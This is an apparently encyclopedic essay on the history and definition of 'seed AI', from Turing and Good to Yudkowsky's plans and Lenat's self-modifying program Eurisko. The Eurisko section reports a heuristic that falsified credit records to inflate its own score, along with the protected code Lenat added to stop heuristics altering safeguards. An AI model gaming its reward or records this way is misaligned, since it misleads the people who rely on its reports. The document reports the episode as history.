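# Seed AI: the idea of an open-domain self-improving machine, and why it is better described as a developing system than as a finished product

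## Where the idea of a seed AI came from

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that starts out weak but can understand and modify its own workings to improve itself. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, each gain would make the system better at producing further gains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught American writer on AI, brought the term "seed AI" into use in 1998. Two years later he helped to found the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that aimed to build one. The institute never did, and later turned to the dangers of advanced AI. The idea itself dates back to the first years of electronic computing.

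### Forerunners, 1950 to 1966

The mathematician Alan Turing came to the subject by estimating how long it would take to program a machine by hand. Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, and guessed that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to play it well. He wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day. At that pace, sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work, so Turing thought a faster method was desirable.

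His quicker method was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the state at birth was simple enough to program, like a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Teaching the machine would then take about as much work as teaching a human child. He did not expect the first child machine to be good, so an experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it.

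Turing thought the teacher would need a language for giving the machine orders, because rewards and punishments carry little information. He had taught a simple child machine of his own a few things, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected the teacher of such a machine to know little about what went on inside it, but still to be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also asked how a machine's rules can change if they completely describe how it will react, a question that applies to any self-changing program. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules while the rules of operation stay fixed, an arrangement he compared to the Constitution of the United States.

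Turing's machine learns, but a person redesigns it. He came closest to describing a machine that improves its own thinking when he suggested that it might work out some of its own rules of reasoning, such as a rule to drop a method once another has proved quicker. Elsewhere in the paper he asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", but left the question open. An atomic pile is supercritical when it is large enough that the disturbance from a stray neutron grows instead of dying away. Turing thought that most human minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, while a few respond with a whole theory.

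I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, used the idea of critical size to make a prediction. In a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) defined learning as modifying a procedure, in the light of experience, in a way that tends to improve it. The method for modifying the procedure is itself a procedure, which he labelled type II, and a system might learn to improve that one too, and so on. Later in the lecture, he said that if people designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one, and then "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He thought it odds-on that someone would develop a really useful artificial brain within a hundred years, and guessed that it would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. Since he suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was near the critical size,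 he expected only a short interval between having no very good machines and having a great many. He valued simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because it would lengthen that interval and give people time to adapt.

The most widely quoted version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). According to Good's own note, reproduced in the blog post *Good 1964*, the text grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963 and a first draft in April 1963. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that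 an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes both the argument and this forecast.

"Unquestionably" is too strong for the premises. They establish that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better, or how much harder each further step would be. According to Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the missing premise that increases in intelligence must bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. Good (1962) had raised a different problem, that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one.

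Good's argument starts with a machine that is already better than people at everything, and this starting point matters most for the history of seed AI. Good thought people would get that far by understanding the brain, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. In his account, the weak early machine does not help to improve itself.

Yampolskiy quotes two remarks, both published in 1966, that come nearer to that. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, and he described a machine improving "both itself and its model of itself". The mathematician John von Neumann, who had died in 1957, wrote about automata that build other automata. He held that below a critical size each generation is poorer than its parent, but that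 above it the process can become explosive, with every automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Minsky described improvement within a single machine that has a model of itself, rather than across generations of machines, and his is the closest of the early statements to what Yudkowsky would describe thirty years later.

### The word, 1998 to 2000

The term "seed AI" came out of an argument about whether machines would stop at the human level of intelligence. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the idea of a technological Singularity, the creation of intelligence greater than human, and he assumed that superhuman machines would follow soon after human-level ones. Max More, a philosopher and the leading figure among the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that anything drastically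 more intelligent would immediately follow.

Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anyone had raised. He tried to answer it by listing the properties of a self-improving machine that would settle the question, then realised that the list needed its own page. That page became "Coding a Transhuman AI". He announced a half-finished version on the Extropians' mailing list on 7 September 1998, when he was 18, and credited More with prompting it. The announcement, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), gives several alternative titles, including "Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences" and "The Art of Seed AIs", and its table of contents lists a chapter called "Seed AIs".

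About an hour later, Yudkowsky replied to More in *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), where he reduced the machine's progress to three quantities. Power is the raw computing capacity available, and efficiency is how well the program uses it. Together they determine the third, intelligence. Intelligence in turn affects efficiency, because a more intelligent program can better optimise its own code. This loop can stall if the gains in efficiency are too small for the hardware. Yudkowsky granted More that it might stall at the human level, since the roughly similar intelligence of all humans could be a sign of a universal bottleneck. But he did not think the human case proved much, because it has no such loop. Genes build a learning process that wires the brain, but the brain never redesigns the genes or the learning process.

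His own estimate was a bottleneck followed by a "sharp snap upwards". The bottleneck would come when the program had to understand its own architecture. The snap would begin below human intelligence and pass it quickly. If the three quantities happened to balance, he thought the machine might stay at the human level for some years, but no more than ten. He offered no measurements to support this, and in 1998 there was no self-improving program of this kind to measure.

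The following year, a list member, Rob Harris, ridiculed talk of a seed AI becoming "a self aware nemesis of humanity". Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: AI*, on 24 November 1999, that he had invented the term. He explained it as an AI that understands and can rewrite its own source code and architecture, and does so repeatedly until it runs out of hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology. He added that he was certainly not worrying about its becoming a nemesis, which seems at odds with what he wrote a few years later.

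That is Yudkowsky's own testimony, given fourteen months after the earliest dated messages. An early version of LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* also credited him, but he founded LessWrong, so the entry adds little evidence. The mailing-list archive does show that he was using the term in public by September 1998.

Yudkowsky claims to have coined the term "seed AI", but not to have originated the idea. On his website, he credits Good with suggesting that a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself. Yudkowsky combined this with Turing's child machine. His machine also begins well below human ability, but it takes over the experimenter's job. It starts redesigning itself while its intelligence is still low, whereas Good reserved that work for an ultraintelligent machine.

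Yudkowsky kept expanding the manuscript. On 18 May 2000, he announced a new version in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a calmer notice for a nanotechnology organisation called the Foresight Institute, he defined a "seed" AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code.

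### A plan to build one

By then Yudkowsky also had a plan for building the machine. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies, organisations and money needed. Version 1.0 went to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He set a target date of 2010 but preferred 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought a seed AI had to come before nanotechnology, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out the human race.

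He believed a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. One team would use up its resources writing and debugging a few simple algorithms. He proposed dividing the work among many people, as the builders of the World Wide Web had done. Volunteers would write the core architecture, "Aicore", as open-source software, and an industry would then grow around it and supply the content.

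Yudkowsky's plan for what the industry would sell was modest. It would offer cheaper software development rather than replacements for human experts, which AI companies had promised before and failed to deliver. He argued that source code was the natural habitat of a computer-based intelligence. People have no "codic cortex", a part of the brain that would perceive programs as the visual cortex perceives scenes. An AI with that sense could begin as an intelligent debugger and later become part of the programming language. Profits would attract more developers and pay for more computing power, and some improvements would go back into the shared architecture. Eventually, a funded project would run the seed AI itself on rented supercomputers.

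The plan was for a nonprofit to coordinate this work, with one or two full-time developers at first and a couple of dozen staff later. Yudkowsky founded it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). According to its tax filings, quoted by Timelines Wiki, its main purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". An announcement of its charitable status, in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, described the aim as "designing, developing, and teaching" the seed AI that would become the first AI to surpass humans.

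Within weeks of the institute's founding, Yudkowsky declared much of the plan obsolete. In January he had held that a lone team could not succeed, but by September he preferred to have a private research team design the seed AI in three stages. The institute would not develop by open source, and the AI industry might be unnecessary. He kept the original scheme only as a fallback, in case the problem proved less tractable than he now expected. In a note added to the plan, he attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI and referred readers to the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI". He cited no working program to support his new view.

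The theory's next form was "General Intelligence and Seed AI", a long online document of 2001. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), posted that August, lists the planned stages of the work. First the parts of the system had to work in isolation. Then they had to produce one "choreographed" thought together. The programmers would choose the thought in advance and debug general machinery until it carried the thought through, without writing any code for that special case. Concepts came next. The programmers might write by hand a symbol for "three billiard balls", then symbols for "three" and "number". They would then delete a symbol and put the program in a simulated world where the missing concept was useful, to see whether it formed the concept itself. Yudkowsky guessed that the program could be taught tic-tac-toe somewhere along this path.

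The new plan, described in the same message, has three stages. In the first, the programmers try to reach general intelligence while the program modifies itself unintelligently in the background, as Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done. In the second, the program applies its growing intelligence to its own design and rewrites itself in machine code. In the third, people help raise its skills to the human level, and the job "begins to look more like teaching and less like programming". Turing had also proposed teaching a machine, but in this plan the teaching comes after the program has rewritten itself.

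Yudkowsky acknowledged that the list left out memory, the senses and much else, including things that had to happen before the first milestone.

In July 2001 the institute also launched a project to build its own programming language, Flare. The program, its data and ideally its running state would all take the form of XML, a text format to which programmers can easily add new elements. Yudkowsky told KurzweilAI that Flare was partly meant to let an AI inspect and modify its own source code (*XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched*, 2001). Dmitriy Myshkin, on becoming project leader, expressed hope in *Fwd: flare announcement* that volunteers would build Flare and so speed up the seed AI work.

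Safety was one component of these plans. In June 2001, the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design for an AI with benevolent goals. In the milestones, Yudkowsky insisted that the goal system be structurally complete before the program began rewriting itself in machine code. In February 2002, he guessed in *Re: AI: This is how we do it* (Yudkowsky, 2002) that 80% of the work of building a seed AI would be building general intelligence, 10% making it self-improving and 10% making it Friendly.

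The most finished statement of the theory came that spring in a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which starts with a theory of the human mind and ends with a part on recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky argued that intelligence is a system of many specialised, interdependent parts, with no single essence. He arranged these parts in five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", by which he meant hoping that one simple principle, such as logic or parallel processing, would yield all the rest.

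From this he drew an account of how a seed AI would grow. Evolution has no foresight, so it had to build up a great deal of complex but unintelligent machinery before general intelligence could appear. Human designers can plan ahead, so they could start with a complete set of crude parts and get "a complete but imbecilic mind", whose small intelligence would then help build the rest. This is a reason to think a seed might be possible, but it doesn't show how crude the parts can be before the whole does nothing useful, and the size of the project depended on that. The essay appeared in print in 2007, in Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*, after he had given up the project it was written to guide.

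### The plan abandoned

Yudkowsky (2008) describes the break in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In late 2002, he looked back at the AI proposals he had drawn up in 1997 and concluded that, if they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed him and everyone else. He had known for some time that an AI's goals might go wrong, and had written about it, but until then he had not felt that failure was a real possibility. He decided that he had to stop and say that he was not ready to write code. He recalled that this admission hurt his standing among people who hoped to build general AI, because they gave credit for programs, or at least for readiness to start writing one.

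He wrote this account six years after the events, as a moral tale for other would-be builders, and the institute's records match it only loosely. The Flare project ended in 2003, yet in April of that year Yudkowsky was still telling supporters that the institute needed bright programmers, according to Timelines Wiki. The institute's tax filings gave its main purpose as creating a self-improving AI until the wording changed in 2007. According to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the institute's later name), it began to concentrate on the risks of AI in 2005. Most likely, Yudkowsky changed his mind privately in 2002 and the organisation took about five years to follow.

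The institute's old recruiting page, "So you want to be a seed AI programmer", outlasted the plan. The blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) describes a machine-learning researcher who thought the page was the work of a crank and held it against everything connected with Yudkowsky. The blogger at first thought the page was a parody.

The target date passed without a seed AI. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) lists among Yudkowsky's failed forecasts a prediction that his team would be able to develop artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, before 2010. Yudkowsky had been a little more careful in the plan, where he called 2010 the probable deadline for getting ahead of nanotechnology, not the most likely date. He was less careful about the difficulty of the work, and thought that a couple of dozen people with unlimited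 time could probably get all the way to the Singularity. In the 2001 milestones he wrote that he already knew how to do many things that should be enough for a "hard takeoff", meaning a climb past human intelligence that needs no significant further human help. Garfinkel's criticism of these forecasts is fair. The nanotechnology that had set the deadline did not arrive on time either. Good had also wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, so Yudkowsky was not the first to predict such a machine within a decade or a few decades.

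Yudkowsky was slower to give up the theory than the project. In July 2006 Eric Baum, who had written a book on the nature of thought, questioned him about the 2002 essay on the institute's mailing list. In his reply, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he still considered the essay a decent hypothesis about how human general intelligence evolved, but he withdrew the word "complex", which the essay had favoured. He argued that calling intelligence complex, without having a specific complex process in mind, was no better than calling it magical, because nobody can know what to expect from either word. He would now describe the growth of human culture only as accelerating, not as exponential, and he was unsure that the evolution of early humans had accelerated at all. He changed less of what he had said about self-improvement. The essay had stated that a seed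 AI is a process whose gains feed back into the intelligence doing the improving. He now preferred to write that it should be possible to construct some minds of that sort, and he stood by the rest.

In 1998 Yudkowsky had answered More with a snap upwards and a ten-year limit, but in later work he treated the speed of the process as unsettled too. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) returns to Good's paragraph and considers how much further improvement a system gets when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, which he called an open problem.

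The wiki entry on seed AI continued to describe the institute as building one until an editor marked the page as out of date. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively and called the idea purely theoretical. In 2025 and 2026, researchers again pursued self-improvement as a practical goal, in systems built on large language models.

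## Eurisko, the early program held up as an example

In his 2000 plan for building a seed AI, Yudkowsky called Eurisko, a program from around 1980 by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, "the best existing example of a seed AI". He also rated it above every other AI program because it had done things no human had done, in fields from game-playing to circuit design. He saw such originality as the mark of a promising program because it creates a chance of profit. But a program can be original without improving itself, so Eurisko's better claim to being a seed AI is that it could rewrite the rules it worked by, including its rules for rewriting rules.

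### From AM to Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of AM, the program Lenat wrote for his doctorate in 1976. AM started with basic concepts of set theory and a few hundred heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest what to try. It made new concepts by altering and combining old ones, then looked for examples and patterns. It reached arithmetic, and *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981) reports that it also reached Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

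Then AM stalled. Greiner, who helped build the language in which Lenat wrote Eurisko, attributed this to AM's fixed design, since the program kept treating numbers as sets and could not inspect or change its own workings. Lenat wanted a program that would find new heuristics for each field it opened up. In his main account of the work, *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), he recalls that this had looked easy because heuristics were just another subject for AM to explore. He began in 1976, and for a long time nearly every heuristic the program produced was useless or worse.

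### Rules that work on rules

Eurisko stored everything in records that Lenat called units, each a list of named slots with values. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had slots for the categories it belonged to, the damage it did, who had created the unit and when. A heuristic was also a unit, with slots for the conditions under which it applied and the actions it called for. Since heuristics operated on units, one heuristic could work on another as readily as on a gun or a number. A project note, *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), gives the example of a rule to destroy any unit that requires too much record-keeping, and adds that the rule might eventually apply to itself.

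Eurisko's units had scores, called Worth, between 0 and 1000. The energy gun had two. One measured how useful the gun was on a ship, and it fell from 500 to 100 as ships armed with it lost simulated battles. The other measured how useful the unit was to the program, and it fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and gained little.

Eurisko worked in three nested loops. It first chose a topic, such as games or number theory, and stayed with it for minutes, hours or, rarely, days of computing time. Each topic had an agenda, a list of tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them. Those reasons could become outdated, so the program re-rated the top task before starting it. It then collected the heuristics that might help and ran them until they finished or used up their allotted time and memory. Afterwards it recorded the resources each heuristic had used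 and what it had produced. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed later.

Lenat follows one heuristic, H12, through this process. Eurisko had used H12 many times, so another heuristic, for trying to generalise anything with a long record of success, added a task to an agenda. When the task came up, a third heuristic made a copy of H12, changing the AND that joined the conditions in its quick first test of relevance to OR. The copy passed the quick test much more often than H12 but passed the full test no more often, so the extra attempts were wasted, and Eurisko deleted the copy.

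The program then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Another banned generalising the quick test at all, and a third banned changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and tracked how well it worked. It kept the rule about AND and OR, and a variant of the rule about the quick test.

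Here Eurisko did change how it would edit its own rules in future, but the gain was small. It had learned to avoid one bad edit, which saves time but doesn't help it find a good one.

Eurisko did worse when it tried to change its own program code. Lenat had stored the main loops as units too, so that Eurisko could redesign them, but its changes to them "always resulted in bugs". He attributed this partly to its inadequate mastery of programming. Smaller edits sometimes worked. Lisp, the underlying language, has two tests for equality, one thorough and the other faster and stricter, and Eurisko went through its own code swapping one for the other. Most of the swaps were useless or harmful, but a few were improvements.

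### Fleets and circuits

Eurisko became famous for winning Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game to Eurisko, and supplied a conventional fleet of twenty large ships to start from. The program varied the fleet at random and simulated battles, which took 2 to 30 minutes each. It compared the winning design with the losing one, turned the differences into design rules and used those rules to guide the next variations.

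Eurisko ended up with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile launchers. The usual opponent brought about twenty very large ships. In a typical first exchange, Eurisko lost fifteen ships and the enemy five, which left 81 against 15. After five exchanges the enemy had no ships left. Eurisko's fleet also included a tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit. Eurisko found that idea by accident, when a lifeboat outlasted the rest of its side in a simulation.

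Lenat entered the fleet in the national tournament in July 1981 and won, although nobody connected with the program had played the game or seen it played. The organisers changed the rules to remove the oddities he had exploited. In 1982 he won again, with a fleet of fast ships that had no armour. The new rules had made many of Eurisko's best designs illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics still held. One was that the right choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. The second win is better evidence of learning than the first, because heuristics the program had worked out under the old rules helped it under the new ones.

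Lenat readily admitted that Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit made no difference, a trick that would be of little use to a real navy.

The circuit work, which aimed to design chips with components stacked in three dimensions, had more practical value. Eurisko first combined pieces of semiconducting material and quickly reinvented well-known parts such as the MOSFET transistor. James Gibbons, the Stanford expert on the project, decided that this was too low a level, and the team switched the search to paths of conduction. Heuristics that favoured symmetry then produced a simple device that computes two logical functions, NAND and OR, at once, and this became the building block of the team's later designs. About one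 in every 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took about ten times as much computing as the fleet designs had.

In mathematics, Eurisko repeated many of AM's results but added less. In about 500 hours, it considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200 as interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics, but Lenat was disappointed that none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. He thought people might already have searched elementary mathematics too thoroughly. Eurisko did best in subjects that few people had explored and that a computer could simulate.

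### The heuristic that took the credit

One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what was so good about it. They watched it closely and found that whenever the program produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Eurisko raised the score of heuristics that contributed to good discoveries, and it let heuristics edit its records. A rule that falsified the records could therefore outscore rules that did useful work, although nobody had programmed Eurisko to cheat. Lenat found this particularly hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard he put there. He had tried to leave everything open to change, but in the end he added a small block of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This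 brought Eurisko closer to what Turing had expected of a learning machine, which was that its rules of operation would stay fixed, like a constitution.

A second fault corrected itself. During what Lenat called an ill-advised experiment, Eurisko produced a heuristic for removing all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were bad. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first Eurisko deleted.

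### Why it stalled

In his 1983 paper, Lenat explains at length why AM stalled, but he presents Eurisko as a success still in progress and looks forward to that year's tournament. Soon afterwards he turned to Cyc, an attempt to write down a vast amount of everyday knowledge by hand, and Eurisko's improvements never accelerated. Explanations of why they didn't are therefore partly extrapolated from AM.

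Lenat's explanation starts with Lisp, the language in which AM stored each mathematical concept, often in just two or three lines. AM's definition of a set of sets tests whether something is a set and whether everything in it is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in that definition gives a list of lists, which is also a sensible thing to study. Because Lisp has deep roots in mathematics, crude edits to short definitions often gave meaningful concepts. As AM built on its discoveries, the definitions grew to half a page, and the same kind of edit mostly produced nonsense.

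Heuristics were in a worse position from the start. Each had one slot for its conditions and another for its actions, and many of those slots held more than a page of code. Over six years Lenat's team, later with some help from the program, divided the two slots into dozens of specialised ones. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations began to produce good heuristics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown concluded more generally that representation has a crucial role in forming theories, and questioned where the meaning of such a program's discoveries resides.

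On this account, Eurisko could continue only if it kept extending its language as its subjects grew more complicated. It sometimes did, as when descriptions of circuits began to list hundreds of parts and it replaced the single slot for parts with separate slots for gates, wires and so on. But people had done much of the redesign that made the program work at all. The change from 60 lines to 3 is good evidence that representation mattered. Lenat's broader list of what makes a subject suitable is weaker, and he conceded that using it to explain his results was circular, because he had derived it from them.

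Yudkowsky later argued instead that Eurisko had too little optimizing power. It changed itself through blind variation or simple rules, and neither can quickly find good changes among so many possible ones. Each improvement therefore led to too few others, and the gains ran out. He thought it lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets a person skip most of the possibilities. He inferred this from the outcome rather than any measurement of how fast the program had improved.

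One of Lenat's experiments partly supports him. When Eurisko simulated the evolution of animals, they hardly improved under random mutation but improved quickly once heuristics guided the changes. The two explanations are also compatible. A good representation makes useful edits common enough for a weak search to find. When the representation stops fitting, the program has to invent a better one, which takes the understanding Yudkowsky thought was missing.

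### How much was Lenat's work

A more sceptical explanation is that there was never much self-improvement to stall, because Lenat was guiding the program. His own paper is the best evidence for this. During the Traveller work, he went through the program's output after every twelve hours or so of machine time, deleting heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he "understood and liked". The work had taken 1,300 hours by the time he wrote the paper, so he must have intervened about a hundred times. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and said that neither could have won alone. He also wrote that all the innovative designs came from the program.

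Other accounts gave the program more credit. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* describes Eurisko as designing the fleet on principles it discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor". Greiner, who worked on the project, was more cautious. In March 1981, about three months before the first tournament, he wrote that the user still made almost all the significant changes, but that he expected the program to start improving itself soon.

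Bobrow (1981), in *Your Paper on Heuristics*, told Lenat that a draft contained so much advertising that the results were hard to make out. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM's behaviour a success but the research a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why the program worked. At MIT, Ken Haase built a new version of Eurisko, called Cyrano, which started with operations on sets and arrived at the concept of number. But Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM's promise had not been fulfilled and that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed.

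Lenat never released Eurisko's code. The blog post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) asked whether Eurisko had been "a gigantic case of Clever Hans", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. The comparison is only partly fair. The tournament wins were public, and it is hard to see how a newcomer could have beaten devoted players two years running without some unusual help. But the wins prove only that the fleets were good, and it is still unclear how much of the design was Lenat's.

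Lenat had said he kept no copy of Eurisko's code, but his old files were in a Stanford archive, behind a password until his death in 2023. That November, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that both programs were there, found by searching for file names from Lenat's thesis. Another programmer, seveno4, then published a version in *EURISKO* that runs on a revived form of the original Lisp system. White_Flame noted that the code had needed almost no changes.

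Eurisko was a real program that ran, contrary to the suspicion that there was none behind the papers, and anyone can now read how it worked. Settling the argument over Lenat's share, however, requires the Traveller material. White_Flame found files related to the game, not clearly separated from the rest, and the players' forum thread *eurisko lives* reported in the year after Lenat's death that the people working on the code had promised to release that part later. Those files could help because every unit has a slot naming the person or heuristic that created it. But the heuristics Lenat deleted each morning may have left no trace. A programmer who later joined him on Cyc recalled that Lenat had worked for three years in a single saved copy of his computer's memory at Xerox, full of forgotten leftovers that could affect how the code behaved. That copy is almost certainly gone.

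## What makes a system a seed AI

Whether a program like Eurisko counts as a seed AI depends on the definition, and Yudkowsky gave more than one.

In 1999, Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code and architecture. In a 2002 essay, he instead described it as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

The words "designed for" make the 2002 definition depend on what the machine's builders made it to do rather than what it can already do. A new machine that cannot yet understand its own code fails the 1999 definition, even though "seed" refers to a beginning, but it can meet the 2002 one. The 2002 definition also requires recursive self-improvement. In 1999 Yudkowsky mentioned this only to explain the machine's purpose, so a program that understood its code and could rewrite it just once would have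 qualified.

A drawback of defining a seed AI by its design is that a program whose builders aimed at all three abilities and achieved none would still qualify. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky also calls a seed AI "a strongly self-improving process", which describes how it behaves. A system fits both descriptions only if its design works, so whether someone built it as a seed AI and whether it improves itself like one are separate questions.

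The LessWrong wiki entry adds the condition that the AI rewrites itself "without human intervention". This doesn't fit the 2002 essay, in which the programmers do nearly all the improving at first. Taken literally, the condition would exclude the machine while it is still a seed.

### The improver and the content base

Yudkowsky divided a self-improving process into the improver, which makes the improvements, and the content base, which is the stock of things it works on. Each addition to the content base can make the next one easier or more valuable. In weak self-improvement this is the only feedback, because the improver acts from outside and its intelligence stays roughly constant. In strong self-improvement, gains in the content base also make the improver more intelligent.

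The speed of growth does not distinguish weak self-improvement from strong. Yudkowsky thought human knowledge had grown exponentially while the brain stayed the same, which is weak self-improvement. He also warned that a strong self-improver might grow more slowly than that in its early stages, because it starts out very poor at improving itself.

Yampolskiy uses the same two terms and adds a level below them, self-modification that improves nothing. He also excludes growth that comes only from extra resources. A system that acquires more memory of the kind it already has will perform better, but it won't be better at improving itself. Designing a faster kind of memory would count.

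In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the subject with the economist Robin Hanson, and in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he used money to explain recursion. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest, so it does not compound. Total earnings after t years rise only from 100,000t to 100,500t. If the person instead starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the holding, y, grows at the rate dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y = 0.04y, which gives y = 100,000e^(0.04t). In general, adding a recursion means replacing y = F(t), where progress depends on elapsed time, with dy/dt = F(y), where the rate of progress depends on the progress so far.

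Compound interest illustrates the difference between a single gain and a repeated one, but not the difference between weak and strong self-improvement. By the 2002 definitions, it is weak, because returns earn further returns while the interest rate and the investor's rule stay constant. It would be strong if growing richer also made the investor better at choosing investments.

Hanson had taken "recursive" to mean a loop of factors that each help the next to grow, and he pointed out that such loops need not accelerate. Yudkowsky replied that recursion is a difference between two versions of a system, not something simply true or false of one. To tell which version a system is, he proposed changing its output and seeing whether its rate of progress changes enormously or only slightly. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had not defined where "slightly" ends. The objection is sound, and it also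 applies to the line between weak and strong self-improvement, because feedback to the improver comes in degrees.

### Self-encapsulation

At first, the programmers are the sole cause of every part of the AI. Once the AI improves a part, the AI becomes one of that part's causes, a process Yudkowsky called self-encapsulation. After that, anything that makes the AI more intelligent also improves one of the part's causes, so the AI may be able to improve the part again.

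Suppose an AI rewrites the routine it uses to search its memory. Later, its programmers give it a better way of forming concepts, which lets it find and fix a flaw it had missed in the search routine. The programmers' one piece of work has produced two improvements. If the new search routine then helps the AI form even better concepts, that is a third. But Yudkowsky stressed that a second round of improvement does not guarantee a third. If the AI has taken over only a few small parts, these secondary gains will be minor compared with the programmers' own work.

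The effect also depends on how deep those parts lie. In Yudkowsky's account, the programmers build subsystems that produce general talents. Those talents, combined with acquired expertise, produce skill in particular fields, such as programming. Ordinary learning uses skill to gain more expertise. A seed AI would also use its skill to strengthen its talents and eventually to rebuild the subsystems, and each of these takes more intelligence than the one before.

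### Six test cases

An optimising compiler run on its own source code improves itself briefly, but it is not a seed AI. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and an optimising compiler also makes the result more efficient without changing what the program does. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can process its own source code. Yampolskiy suggests, as an illustration, that the first pass might bring a gain of 20% and the second 3%, with no further gain after a few more. Later gains are possible if the faster compiler has time to try more optimisations, which makes it slightly better at improving programs. But the compiler has no representation of a program's purpose, so it cannot invent a new kind of optimisation. Yudkowsky compared running such a compiler on itself to buying a single bond.

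In biological evolution, the improver is mutation and natural selection, and the content base is the genes. Yudkowsky classed evolution as weak. He thought the development of human ancestors had accelerated because some adaptations opened the way to others, not because evolution had become smarter.

He acknowledged one complication, that organisms can evolve to be more evolvable. Some genes control large structures, so a small mutation in one can produce a large but coherent change. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) gives this kind of effect more weight. He argues that evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, much as Lenat's AM did in mathematics, unless something keeps narrowing the search as organisms grow more complex. If he is right, the content base does make the improver more effective.

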